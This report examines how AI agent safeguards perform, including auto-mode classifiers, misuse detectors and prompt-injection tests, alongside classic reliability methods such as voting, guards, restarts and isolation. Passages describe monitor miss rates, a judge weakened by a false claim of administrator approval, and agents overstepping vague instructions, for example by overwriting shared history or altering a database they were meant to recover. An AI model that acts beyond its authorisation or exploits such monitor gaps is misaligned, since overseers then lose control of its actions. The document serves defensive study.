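| Auto mode, August 2026 | Anthropic | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% | |
| | | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Trębacz and colleagues | Real requests that users had approved | | 0.9% |
| | | Artificial cases of an agent overstepping | 9.7% | |
| | | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% | |

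The 17 per cent figure is the most relevant to ordinary use, because it comes from actions an agent actually attempted. With only 52 cases, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not authorised it to overwrite the project's shared history.

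Auto mode's two stages also show the trade-off between misses and false blocks. A fast filter, told to block when in doubt, had a miss rate of 6.6 per cent on the 52 cases and a false-block rate of 8.5 per cent on real traffic. A slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the filter flags, cut the false-block rate to 0.4 per cent but raised the miss rate to 17 per cent.

Part of the 81 per cent comes from unchecked actions. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without the classifier's approval, and these edits made up 37 per cent of the actions in the test. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures and Anthropic's to the different workload and don't regard the two as contradictory. Their test gives good reason to be careful with vague instructions, but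 it doesn't measure how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

### Compared with what?

People who approve an agent's actions by hand also miss dangerous ones. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an agent and were asked to approve its commands. At some point, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. But real users approve 97 per cent of requests. Almost all of those are harmless, and people tend to stop reading requests in that situation.

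Comparing a wrapper with no wrapper at all can show that it adds little. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, ran 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 per cent, so the wrapper had almost nothing left to stop. A wrapper's effect is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19 per cent of the time with full access and 5.8 per cent with Auto-review.

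### Error rates of conversation classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers against weapons misuse screen a different population, in which almost everyone is asking about something other than weapons. The rate fell from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent between the two versions, but the samples differed. The older system was measured on 5,000 conversations, and the newer one on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues also report a rate of 0.073 per cent for their own version of the older design, which suggests that the new design accounts for only a small part of the drop.

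No miss rate is reported for real traffic, because nobody knows how many harmful requests went undetected. In testing, attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the newer system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older one. A serious weakness here is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. These rates are useful for comparing the two systems, but they are a poor guide to the chance that a skilled attacker will succeed, because one working attack can be reused.

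Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude assess each conversation for misuse right after it replies. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Claude Fable 5 these assessments flag 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The comparison is with another classifier, so harm that both overlook doesn't count as a miss.

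A false-positive rate of 1 per cent would be a problem for a gate on this much traffic. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, there would be about 13 false alarms for every correct one. But Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* notes that self-assessment only marks conversations for later investigation and blocks nothing. A false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt the user, and reviewers can start with the conversations that Claude rated most urgent.

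## Replicas and voting compared with a single guard

One way to handle a checker that makes mistakes is to add more checkers. Engineers have long done the same with components, running several at once and acting on the majority answer. Voting doesn't require anyone to write down acceptability properties, because the components' answers are compared with one another. But it works well only if the components make different mistakes, and programs and language models often make the same ones.

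### Von Neumann's unreliable gates

In January 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann lectured in California on how to build a dependable machine out of parts that sometimes fail. In the published notes, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, he uses a part called a majority gate. It takes three yes-or-no inputs and outputs the answer that at least two of them share. Each time it operates, it outputs the opposite answer with probability ε.

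Suppose three copies of a machine feed their answers into such a gate. Each copy is wrong with probability η, and the copies err independently. Any given pair of copies is wrong with probability η², and there are three pairs. Adding these up counts the case where all three copies are wrong three times instead of once, so the chance that at least two are wrong is 3η² − 2η³. The final answer is wrong if most copies are wrong and the gate works, or if most copies are right and the gate fails. Together, these give a new error probability η′:

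η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If each copy is wrong 20 per cent of the time and the gate 1 per cent, then 3η² − 2η³ is 0.104, and η′ is 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.104, or about 11.2 per cent. The designer can now treat the three copies and their gate as one machine, build three of those and add another gate. Here is what repeated voting does with gates of different quality:

| Gate's error rate ε | One copy | After one vote | After two | After three | In the long run |
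|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 20% | 11.2% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.03% |
| 8% | 20% | 16.7% | 14.3% | 12.6% | 10.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 26.2% | 30.2% | 33.1% | 50% |

In the last row, voting makes the machine worse until its answers are no better than a coin toss. Voting stops changing the error rate when η′ = η. If ε is less than 1/6, the only such point below one half is ½(1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))). If ε is 1/6 or more, there is no such point below one half, and every vote pushes the error rate closer to one half.

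Even with good gates, the error rate can't fall below ε, because the last gate itself fails with probability ε. Von Neumann avoided this limit by replacing each wire with a bundle of wires and reading the bundle as a yes only if nearly all its wires carry a yes. No single gate then determines the result, and with good enough gates and enough wires, the chance of failure can be as small as the designer likes.

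Voting requires an enormous number of parts. Three rounds take 27 copies of the original machine. Von Neumann's rigorous construction for whole networks needs gates that fail less than 0.73 per cent of the time, and it roughly triples the number of parts whenever the longest chain of gates grows by one. A chain of ten gates would need about 59,000 parts, and he called the procedure impractical.

### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

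Parts that wear out tend to fail at different times, but copies of a program all contain the same faults and fail on the same inputs. Chen and Avižienis therefore proposed N-version programming in 1978. Several teams write the program separately from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes a vote on their outputs. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used two to control signals, which turned red if their outputs differed.

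The expected gain depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported the first experiment designed to test it. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and all of them then ran on the same million inputs. The researchers compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

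Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They actually did so on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults turned up in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the task required. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. In the researchers' first analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities. The researchers didn't think the specification caused any of them.

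Knight and Leveson had studied one fairly small program, and they concluded only that voting would be less reliable than the theory promised, not that it was useless. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the pair accused these critics of making inaccurate statements. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, argued more broadly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could establish independence for software that must almost never fail, because joint failures would be too rare to count.

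### Why working separately isn't enough

Independently written programs can fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) summarises earlier mathematical work on this.

Suppose no version ever fails on 99 per cent of inputs, and on the other 1 per cent each version has a 10 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000 overall. A majority vote among three versions fails on 3(0.1)² − 2(0.1)³ = 2.8 per cent of the hard inputs, or 280 inputs in a million overall, so voting cuts the failure rate by a factor of only about 3.6. If the versions had the same overall failure rate but failed independently across all inputs, the vote would fail about 3 times in a million, an improvement of more than 300 times.

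In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents and found an improvement of about this size. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entrance test. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

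Voting still helped a good deal. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote among three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, the average group would have had less than one failure in the million tests.

Writing the programs in different languages seems to have made little difference. Shape of Code reports that at least two programs in the same language failed on 426 inputs for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Only 429 inputs caused joint failures in total, so at least 416 must have made two or more programs fail in each language.

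### Language models that agree on wrong answers

Different language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both erred picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. Errors coincided more among more accurate models, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

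This is a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models, that model gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own. It overrated weaker models in particular, and often overrated models from its own company the most.

Forecasts show the same pattern. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the models are about equally good, averaging three forecasts with that correlation cuts the squared error by roughly 15 per cent. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging would cut it by more than half.

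A designer who wants models that err differently can compare patterns in their text, but comparing the meaning of their answers doesn't seem to help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much one model's text helps a compression program to shrink another's, which indicates how many patterns the two share. They tested 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6, on separate sets of questions. The pairs with the least similar patterns still shared more wrong answers than chance would explain, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs, a useful but modest reduction. Differences in meaning did not predict such a reduction.

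Calculations that ignore shared errors can be far too optimistic. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a model errs on 5 per cent of steps, a vote among five reduces this to 0.11 per cent. They assume that errors are independent, citing the use of different random seeds. But if every model makes the same mistake on 1 per cent of steps, the vote will be wrong at least that often, about nine times the calculated rate, and adding voters won't help.

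### A million steps without an error

Voting can work extremely well on the right task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move spoils it.

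The researchers made a separate request to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. The request contained the overall strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the new position. The system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and has only one wrong answer to choose from, the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

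pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The table shows the effect if one answer in 1,000 is wrong, which is about the model's real error rate:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Wrong moves to expect in the whole puzzle |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (the first answer wins) | 1 in 1,000 | 1,049 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 0.001 |

With a lead of three, the system solved the puzzle without a single error. Several features of the task made the votes informative:

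- Each step was tiny and had exactly one right answer, so the system could compare answers character by character.
- The model was much more likely to give the right answer than any wrong one. If it had preferred a wrong move at even one step, more votes would only have made that move more certain to win.
- Most errors were random slips. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times.
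- The system discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, instead of trying to repair them. Such answers were more often wrong, and keeping them led to many more steps at which the first two votes were both wrong.

Even so, a few steps were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers had also supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether the model could carry out a plan, not make one. They don't claim that every important task breaks down into steps like these. Repeated votes could correct an amount the invoice assistant occasionally misreads, but they would not help if a forged invoice looked genuine to the model every time.

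### Several models as protection against outages

Models that make the same mistakes may still break down at different times. *DARMOK* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a system that solves cryptic crosswords by cross-checking three models, with a fourth working on the whole grid. On 463 test clues, removing two of the three models did not change the number of correct answers.

In the final of the *Times* Crossword Championship in October 2026, the main model's service suddenly slowed down, and the model ran out of time on 23 of the 30 clues in the opening pass. The other models supplied 17 of the final answers, and the system completed the grid without an error and faster than any human finalist. An outage at one company doesn't usually affect the others, so failures of this kind are much closer to being independent, as voting requires.

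### A guard that may be perfect

A designer can pair one complex component with a simple guard, as in the Simplex architecture and the payment gate, instead of using several components of the same kind. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK uses a similar arrangement to shut down its reactor. The main protection system contains about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults, so it was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when the reactor has to shut down. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut down the reactor on its own.

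With two complex systems, multiplying the failure rates would be wrong, because a demand that defeats one is more likely to defeat the other. The correct figure is the product of the two rates plus a term for how far they find the same demands difficult, and usually nobody knows that term. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by asking a different question about the backup. They consider the chance that it contains any fault at all, rather than how often it fails:

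1. The reactor stays on when it shouldn't only if both systems fail on the same demand.
2. The backup can fail only if it has a fault. The chance of a joint failure is therefore no greater than the chance that the main system fails on this demand and the backup has a fault somewhere.
3. The backup either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the demand. Knowing that it has one says nothing about whether the main system will fail this time.
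4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

If the main system fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 per cent chance that the backup is imperfect, the two fail together on at most 1 demand in 100,000. This bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does. Littlewood and Rushby apply the same reasoning to a simple monitor that watches a working component, which is the role a wrapper plays.

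The bound means there is a 99 per cent chance that no failure will ever get past the guard and a 1 per cent chance that many or all will, not that one in every 100 will. The chance of at least one joint failure is therefore no more than 1 per cent, even over a million demands.

The calculation needs several things to be true:

- The guard has to be simple enough for someone to make a serious case that it is perfect, preferably with a mathematical proof. If it fails even once in testing, the case collapses.
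- The rule has to be right as well as the code. A proof that the code follows a mistaken rule doesn't make the guard perfect.
- The guard has to be able to make the system safe by itself.
- The component's failure rate has to come from tests that resemble real use. If an attacker controls the payment assistant, it may try to break the cap every time. Its failure rate is then close to 1, and the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100.

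The bound also covers only dangers that the guard misses. The component can't cancel a false alarm, so the designer has to show separately that false alarms are rare or do little harm.

### When one doubt feeds the other

Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and a reason to doubt one may also be a reason to doubt the other. For example, if the main system fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, the backup's developers may have misunderstood them too.

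Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of such a misunderstanding:

| | Main system fails | Backup is imperfect | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Requirements understood (90%) | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.25 in 100,000 |
| Requirements misunderstood (10%) | 0.55% | 5.5% | 30 in 100,000 |
| Average | 0.1% | 1% | 3.3 in 100,000 |

The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 per cent, but the true bound is more than three times their product.

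Littlewood and Rushby suggest adding a separate allowance, C, for anything that could defeat both systems at once, so the bound becomes roughly C plus the product of the two probabilities. They think 1 in 100,000 is a reasonable value for C, in line with a limit that British nuclear regulators recommend, and this brings the total in the original example to about 2 in 100,000. As the two probabilities shrink, C soon makes up most of the total. If both improved to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000.

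Assessors can also state how confident they are in each number. If they are 95 per cent sure that the main system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000, and 90 per cent sure that the chance of the backup containing a fault is below 1 in 10,000, they can be at least 85 per cent sure that both fail together on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million. They multiply the two bounds and add the two doubts, 5 and 10 per cent, which is valid even if the doubts are linked.

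Sometimes the machinery makes a guard depend on a correct diagnosis of the component it checks. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A faulty control computer couldn't get its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer passed on its alarm only if it detected that both control computers had failed, and it didn't detect that they had.

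### Why a classifier doesn't qualify

A learned classifier can't be considered possibly perfect, because testing has already shown that it makes mistakes, as it did with Anthropic's auto mode. The chance that such a guard is imperfect is 100 per cent, so the bound is the component's own failure rate, as if the guard weren't there. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, likewise restrict the simple product to guards that are simple enough to be possibly perfect.

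Better training wouldn't remove the obstacle, since even flawless code can be checking an unreliable sign of danger. In May 1997, an Airbus A300 stalled, and its monitoring software received readings that showed the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. The software treated such readings as evidence of a faulty data connection and reset it, which blanked the pilots' instruments as they fought to recover. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the software had worked as its designers specified. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the reliability of the match between a monitored sign and the real danger varies from case to case and can never be considered perfect. The same is true of a score for "harmful" or "private" text.

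A classifier can still be worth having, but its benefit has to be measured on the component's own failures. Suppose an assistant proposes something harmful once in 1,000 actions, and the classifier misses 10 per cent of harmful actions in a standard test. Multiplying these rates suggests that 1 in 10,000 actions will be harmful and get past the classifier. If the classifier is built on a model similar to the assistant's and misses half of the assistant's harmful actions, the real figure is 1 in 2,000.

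### Stacking guards

With several guards, the designer also has to decide how many must object before the system blocks an action. Suppose each of three guards has a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false-block rate of 2 per cent, and they err independently:

| The system blocks an action if | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| A single guard, working alone, objects | 10% | 2% |
| Any of the three objects | 0.1% | 5.9% |
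| At least two object | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| All three object | 27.1% | 0.0008% |

A majority vote improves both rates, while the other two rules each improve one rate and worsen the other. Most designers who speak of layers of defence mean the rule in the second row, where one objection is enough.

These figures get much worse if the guards tend to miss the same harmful actions. When voters answer an open question, their wrong answers can differ, and the disagreement reveals that something is wrong. Two guards that miss the same harmful action always agree, because both return "allow".

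Suppose the first guard lets through 100 of 1,000 harmful actions, and the second also misses 100 of the 1,000 when tested alone. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 10 actions get past both. The more their mistakes overlap, the more actions get through, up to all 100 if both guards miss the same ones. Testing each guard separately gives a 10 per cent miss rate in all these cases, so the designer has to test the second guard on the actions the first one missed.

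When a second guard shares many of the first guard's misses, it catches fewer additional harmful actions but doesn't block fewer harmless ones. At the firm whose assistant proposes 100,000 actions a day, 100 of them harmful, the first guard misses 10 harmful actions. If the second guard also misses 60 per cent of those, it catches 4 and could stop almost 2,000 more harmless actions. An attacker can increase this overlap. In Ray's experiment, the same false claim of an administrator's approval weakened most of the judges, so a second judge would often have been a poor defence against it.

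A second layer adds the most when it uses different information or does a different job. In the *guardscope* test, for example, the check on tool calls and the check in the operating system's kernel covered different actions. Similarly, a classifier that reads invoices for signs of fraud has little in common with a gate that caps payments, so the cap still applies if the classifier misses a forgery.

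Two simple gates can also share a mistake. The argument for multiplying probabilities applies to a component's failure and a guard's imperfection, not to the imperfections of two guards. If the firm meant to cap payments to each company, but both gates count payments to each bank account, a supplier with two accounts gets past both.

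## Restarting, isolating, verifying or retraining the component

A designer who can't find a good enough guard, or lacks the resources for several versions of the component, can instead restart the component when it fails, confine the damage it can do, prove it correct before using it, or train it to behave better.

### Why a retry often works

Restarting a program and repeating the failed operation often works, even when nobody knows what went wrong. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) explained why by dividing software faults into Bohrbugs and Heisenbugs. A Bohrbug, named for Niels Bohr's solid model of the atom, causes a failure every time the program does the same thing. A Heisenbug, named for Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, tends to vanish when someone looks for it.

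Many Heisenbugs are race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Suppose the invoice firm's software reads a supplier's account number while another program is still updating it. The software gets half of the old number and half of the new one, rejects the number as invalid, and stops. A moment later the update is complete, so a retry succeeds. But retrying won't help if the software crashes on every invoice dated 29 February.

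Gray worked at Tandem Computers, which ran important programs as process pairs. The primary process checks its own data and stops at the first error, and a backup then takes over and retries the operation. Gray examined error logs from several dozen systems running one such program, which queued documents for printing. Of 132 software faults, only one also stopped the backup. He reasoned that testing had already removed most Bohrbugs, because they are easy to reproduce.

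Restarting is much less likely to fix faults in other software. Of the serious faults that users reported in the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database in the late 1990s, 72 to 87 per cent could be repeated whatever else the computer was doing. Only 5 to 14 per cent came from conditions likely to clear up by themselves. Bug reports probably exaggerate the share of repeatable faults, since users find those easier to report, but Gray's figure comes from a single mature program, so it is a poor guide to new software.

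### Going back to a saved state

A program that restarts in the middle of a job may leave its data half changed. To prevent this, a system can save a checkpoint, a copy of the program's state, and roll back to it after a failure. Databases use transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. If a program subtracts $400 from one account and crashes before adding it to another, the database undoes the subtraction. Gray combined transactions with process pairs, so the database undoes whatever the primary left unfinished and the backup starts again from the original request.

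Recovery blocks, which the computer scientist Brian Randell proposed in the 1970s, can also deal with Bohrbugs, because they retry with a different program:

1. Save the current values of the program's variables.
2. Run the main version.
3. Apply an acceptance test to the result, and continue if it passes.
4. If it fails, restore the saved values and run an alternative version, then test again.

For a routine that sorts invoices by date, the test could check that the dates are in order and that no invoice is missing. An empty list would pass a test that checked only the order. The acceptance test serves the same function as a wrapper's monitor and has the same weakness, because a wrong result that passes the test triggers no recovery. Hecht, who applied recovery blocks to navigation software, adds that the backup must be deliberately different from the original and that error detection must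 be as independent as possible of the code it protects.

A recovery block runs the second version only when the first one fails, which saves computing time compared with voting. In one trial of this general type of software fault tolerance, Anderson, Barrett and colleagues ran a naval command and control system through simulated battles and found a significant improvement in reliability.

Rollback becomes harder when several programs exchange messages. Suppose the program that reads invoices rolls back to a point before it sent one to the payment program. The payment program now has a message that the invoice program has no record of sending, so it has to roll back too. That may undo messages it sent to a third program. Randell and Xu (2025) recall that this "domino effect" can leave a group of programs with no usable saved state. The programs have to coordinate their checkpoints to avoid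 it.

### Restarting one part at a time

In the early 2000s, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley developed recovery-oriented computing, which treats bugs as inevitable and focuses on recovering from them quickly. In *Microreboot*, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues tried restarting only the faulty part of a program. They built an auction website from small components and injected three faults into it while 500 simulated customers were using it. When they restarted the whole server process after each fault, which took about 19 seconds, 11,752 requests failed. When they restarted only the affected components, which took less than a second, 233 failed.

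Because such a restart disrupts so little, false alarms do little harm. The recovery software can restart a component on weak evidence of a fault, whereas a gate that blocked payments on equally weak evidence would stop many genuine ones. If restarting the component doesn't help, the software restarts progressively larger parts of the system and finally calls a person.

The method works only if components keep their important data somewhere else, such as a database. Other components must also be able to repeat an interrupted request, undoing its effects first if necessary. Some faults needed more than a small restart. Memory leaks outside the application required a restart of the server process or the whole machine, and damaged database tables needed repair. If a fault had swapped two users' identity numbers, a restart got the site working again, but somebody often had to correct the stored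 data by hand.

Something also has to trigger the restart. Simple checks for error messages missed subtle failures, such as a change to the dollar amount of a bid. Candea and colleagues could detect these only by sending every request to a second, healthy copy of the site and comparing the responses.

Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, builds partial restarts into a program's structure. An Erlang program consists of many small processes that share no memory, and supervisor processes restart those that crash. If a process crashes too often within a set time, its supervisor shuts down, and the supervisor above it can restart a larger part of the program. Without this limit, a Bohrbug could cause restarts forever.

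### When the money has already gone

Rolling back a database doesn't reverse a payment. If the invoice assistant pays a supplier $400 and crashes before recording it, the invoice will still look unpaid after the restart, and the assistant may pay it again. The firm can prevent this by giving each invoice a unique payment number, provided the bank ignores a second request with the same number. If the supplier does get paid twice, the firm has to ask for a refund.

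Rolling back the assistant could also let payments exceed the cap. If the rollback resets the gate's running total from $400 to zero, the supplier can receive another $1,000, for a total of $1,400. The gate therefore has to keep its total in storage that the rollback doesn't affect.

Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000), in *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, looked for a way to hide failures from users without help from a program's developer. Their example is a program that tosses a coin. If it displays "heads", crashes, and displays "tails" after a retry, the user has seen output that no correct run could produce. The recovery system therefore has to save the result of the toss before the program displays it. But if a fault has already corrupted the program's state, the system saves the corruption too, and the program crashes again after every recovery.

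This kind of recovery worked well when a machine simply stopped, and it slowed several real programs by no more than 12 per cent. But for more than 90 per cent of application faults, the need to save work conflicted with the need to discard it. A gate that can recognise a bad payment avoids this conflict because it acts before there is anything to undo.

### Retrying an AI agent

Language models often give different answers to the same request, so an agent that fails a task may succeed on a second try. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) gave 87 command-line tasks to three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol, from least to most capable). Each version attempted every task twice under identical conditions and succeeded exactly once on 16 to 19 of them. A retry could correct many of these failures, but only if someone noticed them. In the experiment, a test program, which most users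 don't have, checked the finished work.

Asking the agent to check its own work did little. Agarwal and Jain wrote rules for particular mistakes that agents had made on these tasks, and compared them with more general advice on the 14 tasks the rules covered. Terra made 28 attempts under each condition:

| What the agent received | Successful attempts |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 39% |
| An instruction to verify the result | 39% |
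| An instruction to reconsider the solution | 43% |
| General advice at the moments when a rule would have applied | 36% |
| Specific rules | 61% |

One common mistake was to start a server that shut down as soon as the agent finished. The corresponding rule was to start the server so that it would outlast the agent's session, and then to test it separately. The benefit may be smaller on new tasks because the samples are small, the rules came from failures on the same set of tasks, and Agarwal and Jain work for the company Failproof AI.

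Another wrapper rule makes rollback possible by blocking any command that could change a damaged database until the agent has made a complete copy. Before the rule existed, an agent had opened the only copy of such a database and altered the data it was supposed to recover.

Retries can also do harm. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analyses 150 incidents in systems that combine AI models with other software. In one, a tool returned a badly formatted reply, and the system repeated the request all weekend at a cost of $2,400. The system did not wait longer after each failed attempt, and it had no rule against retrying this error. A spending cap would have limited the loss but would not have fixed the fault.

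In 51 per cent of the incidents, the system produced wrong results while passing all its health checks. People took an average of 4.2 days to discover these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. One company's system rebuilt its document index with a different model from the one that processed users' questions. For the next nine days, it gave fluent answers based on irrelevant documents, until a user complained.

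Restarting a component can't help with a failure nobody has noticed, but a wrapper that checks the content can detect it. Paul and Nandy built a test system with six parts and injected faults into it. Checks between the parts, such as whether the documents resembled the question, caught 73 per cent of the silent failures. Paul and Nandy designed the faults themselves and tested only one system, so the figure doesn't show what share of the 150 real incidents such checks would have prevented.

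### Keeping a faulty driver away from the kernel

Isolation limits how far a failure can spread. The usual method is to give each program its own address space, a region of memory that other programs can't reach. If a program tries to write outside it, the processor blocks the write and alerts the operating system.

Device drivers, the programs that operate hardware such as sound cards, have traditionally run inside the operating system's kernel without this protection. A single bad write by a driver can therefore crash the whole computer. Swift, Bershad and Levy, in *Improving the Reliability of Commodity Operating Systems*, cite a finding that drivers caused 85 per cent of recently reported failures in Windows XP. Their system, Nooks, protects Linux as follows:

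1. It lets each driver write only to its own part of the kernel's memory.
2. When a driver needs to change the kernel's data, Nooks gives it a copy, checks the result as far as it can, and copies the changes back.
3. It keeps a list of everything the driver is using.
4. If the driver makes an improper request or writes where it shouldn't, Nooks stops it, releases what it was using and restarts it.

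Nooks thus combines isolation with wrappers and restarts. Swift and colleagues tested it on two network drivers, a sound driver, a file system and a small web server that ran inside the kernel. They ran 2,000 trials, each with five random errors in the code, and repeated the same trials without the protection:

| Result | Ordinary Linux | With Nooks |
|---|---:|---:|
| The whole system crashed | 317 | 4 |
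| Only the driver or other extension failed | 512 | 212 |

In the four remaining crashes, the system deadlocked, with its parts waiting for one another forever. Nooks reduced the other failures by less because it often couldn't detect them. For example, a network driver that stops sending data without breaking any memory rule looks much like an idle one.

Restarting the file system after a failure left files missing or damaged in 90 per cent of cases, because the disk was only partly up to date. When the researchers had Nooks write the waiting data to disk first, the share fell to 10 per cent. Isolation had protected the rest of the system, but protecting the files also required a recovery step specific to file systems.

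The slowdown depended on how often a program crossed the boundary. Playing music was no slower, and network traffic fell by about 3 per cent. The web server, which crossed the boundary more than 60,000 times a second, delivered 60 per cent fewer pages.

Swift and colleagues designed Nooks for "mistakes, not abuse". A malicious driver could get around it because drivers still run with the kernel's full privileges. Nooks also lets through a network message that is one byte too short, an error that only a wrapper that checks the message itself would catch.

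### Giving a component less to damage

A sandbox extends isolation beyond memory to files, network connections and other programs. Its permissions should follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each component only the access it needs for its job. The invoice assistant needs to read invoices and propose payments, but it doesn't need the bank password or permission to edit the supplier list.

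Limits of this kind don't depend on recognising a bad action, so a convincing forged invoice can't bypass them. But they are crude, because the firm can't remove the assistant's ability to propose payments, and a sandbox can't tell a proposal to pay a genuine invoice from one to pay a fake. A wrapper can use the amount, the recipient and earlier payments to decide whether to allow a proposed payment. The wrapper in turn depends on isolation to keep the assistant from accessing the bank account and the gate's total.

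Isolation can also protect shared resources. Paul and Nandy studied 10 incidents in which a tool responded too slowly. In 8 of them, that one tool cut the whole system's output by 60 to 80 per cent. When they gave each part of their test system its own memory, connections and request limits, the share of requests affected by a fault fell from 78 to 28 per cent, but the system's peak memory use rose by 18 per cent.

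### Proving the component correct

Engineers verify a component to show that it can't fail and so doesn't need a wrapper. Testing can't establish this for the most critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from the requirement that an aircraft system may fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about 50–50. Showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years.

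Engineers who know a system's design can predict more from the same amount of testing. If they have examined the system and are 95 per cent confident that it has no faults, then n hours without failure support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours. The strongest evidence they can get from examining the system is a mathematical proof. They write a precise specification and prove that every possible run of the code satisfies it, and a computer checks each step of the proof.

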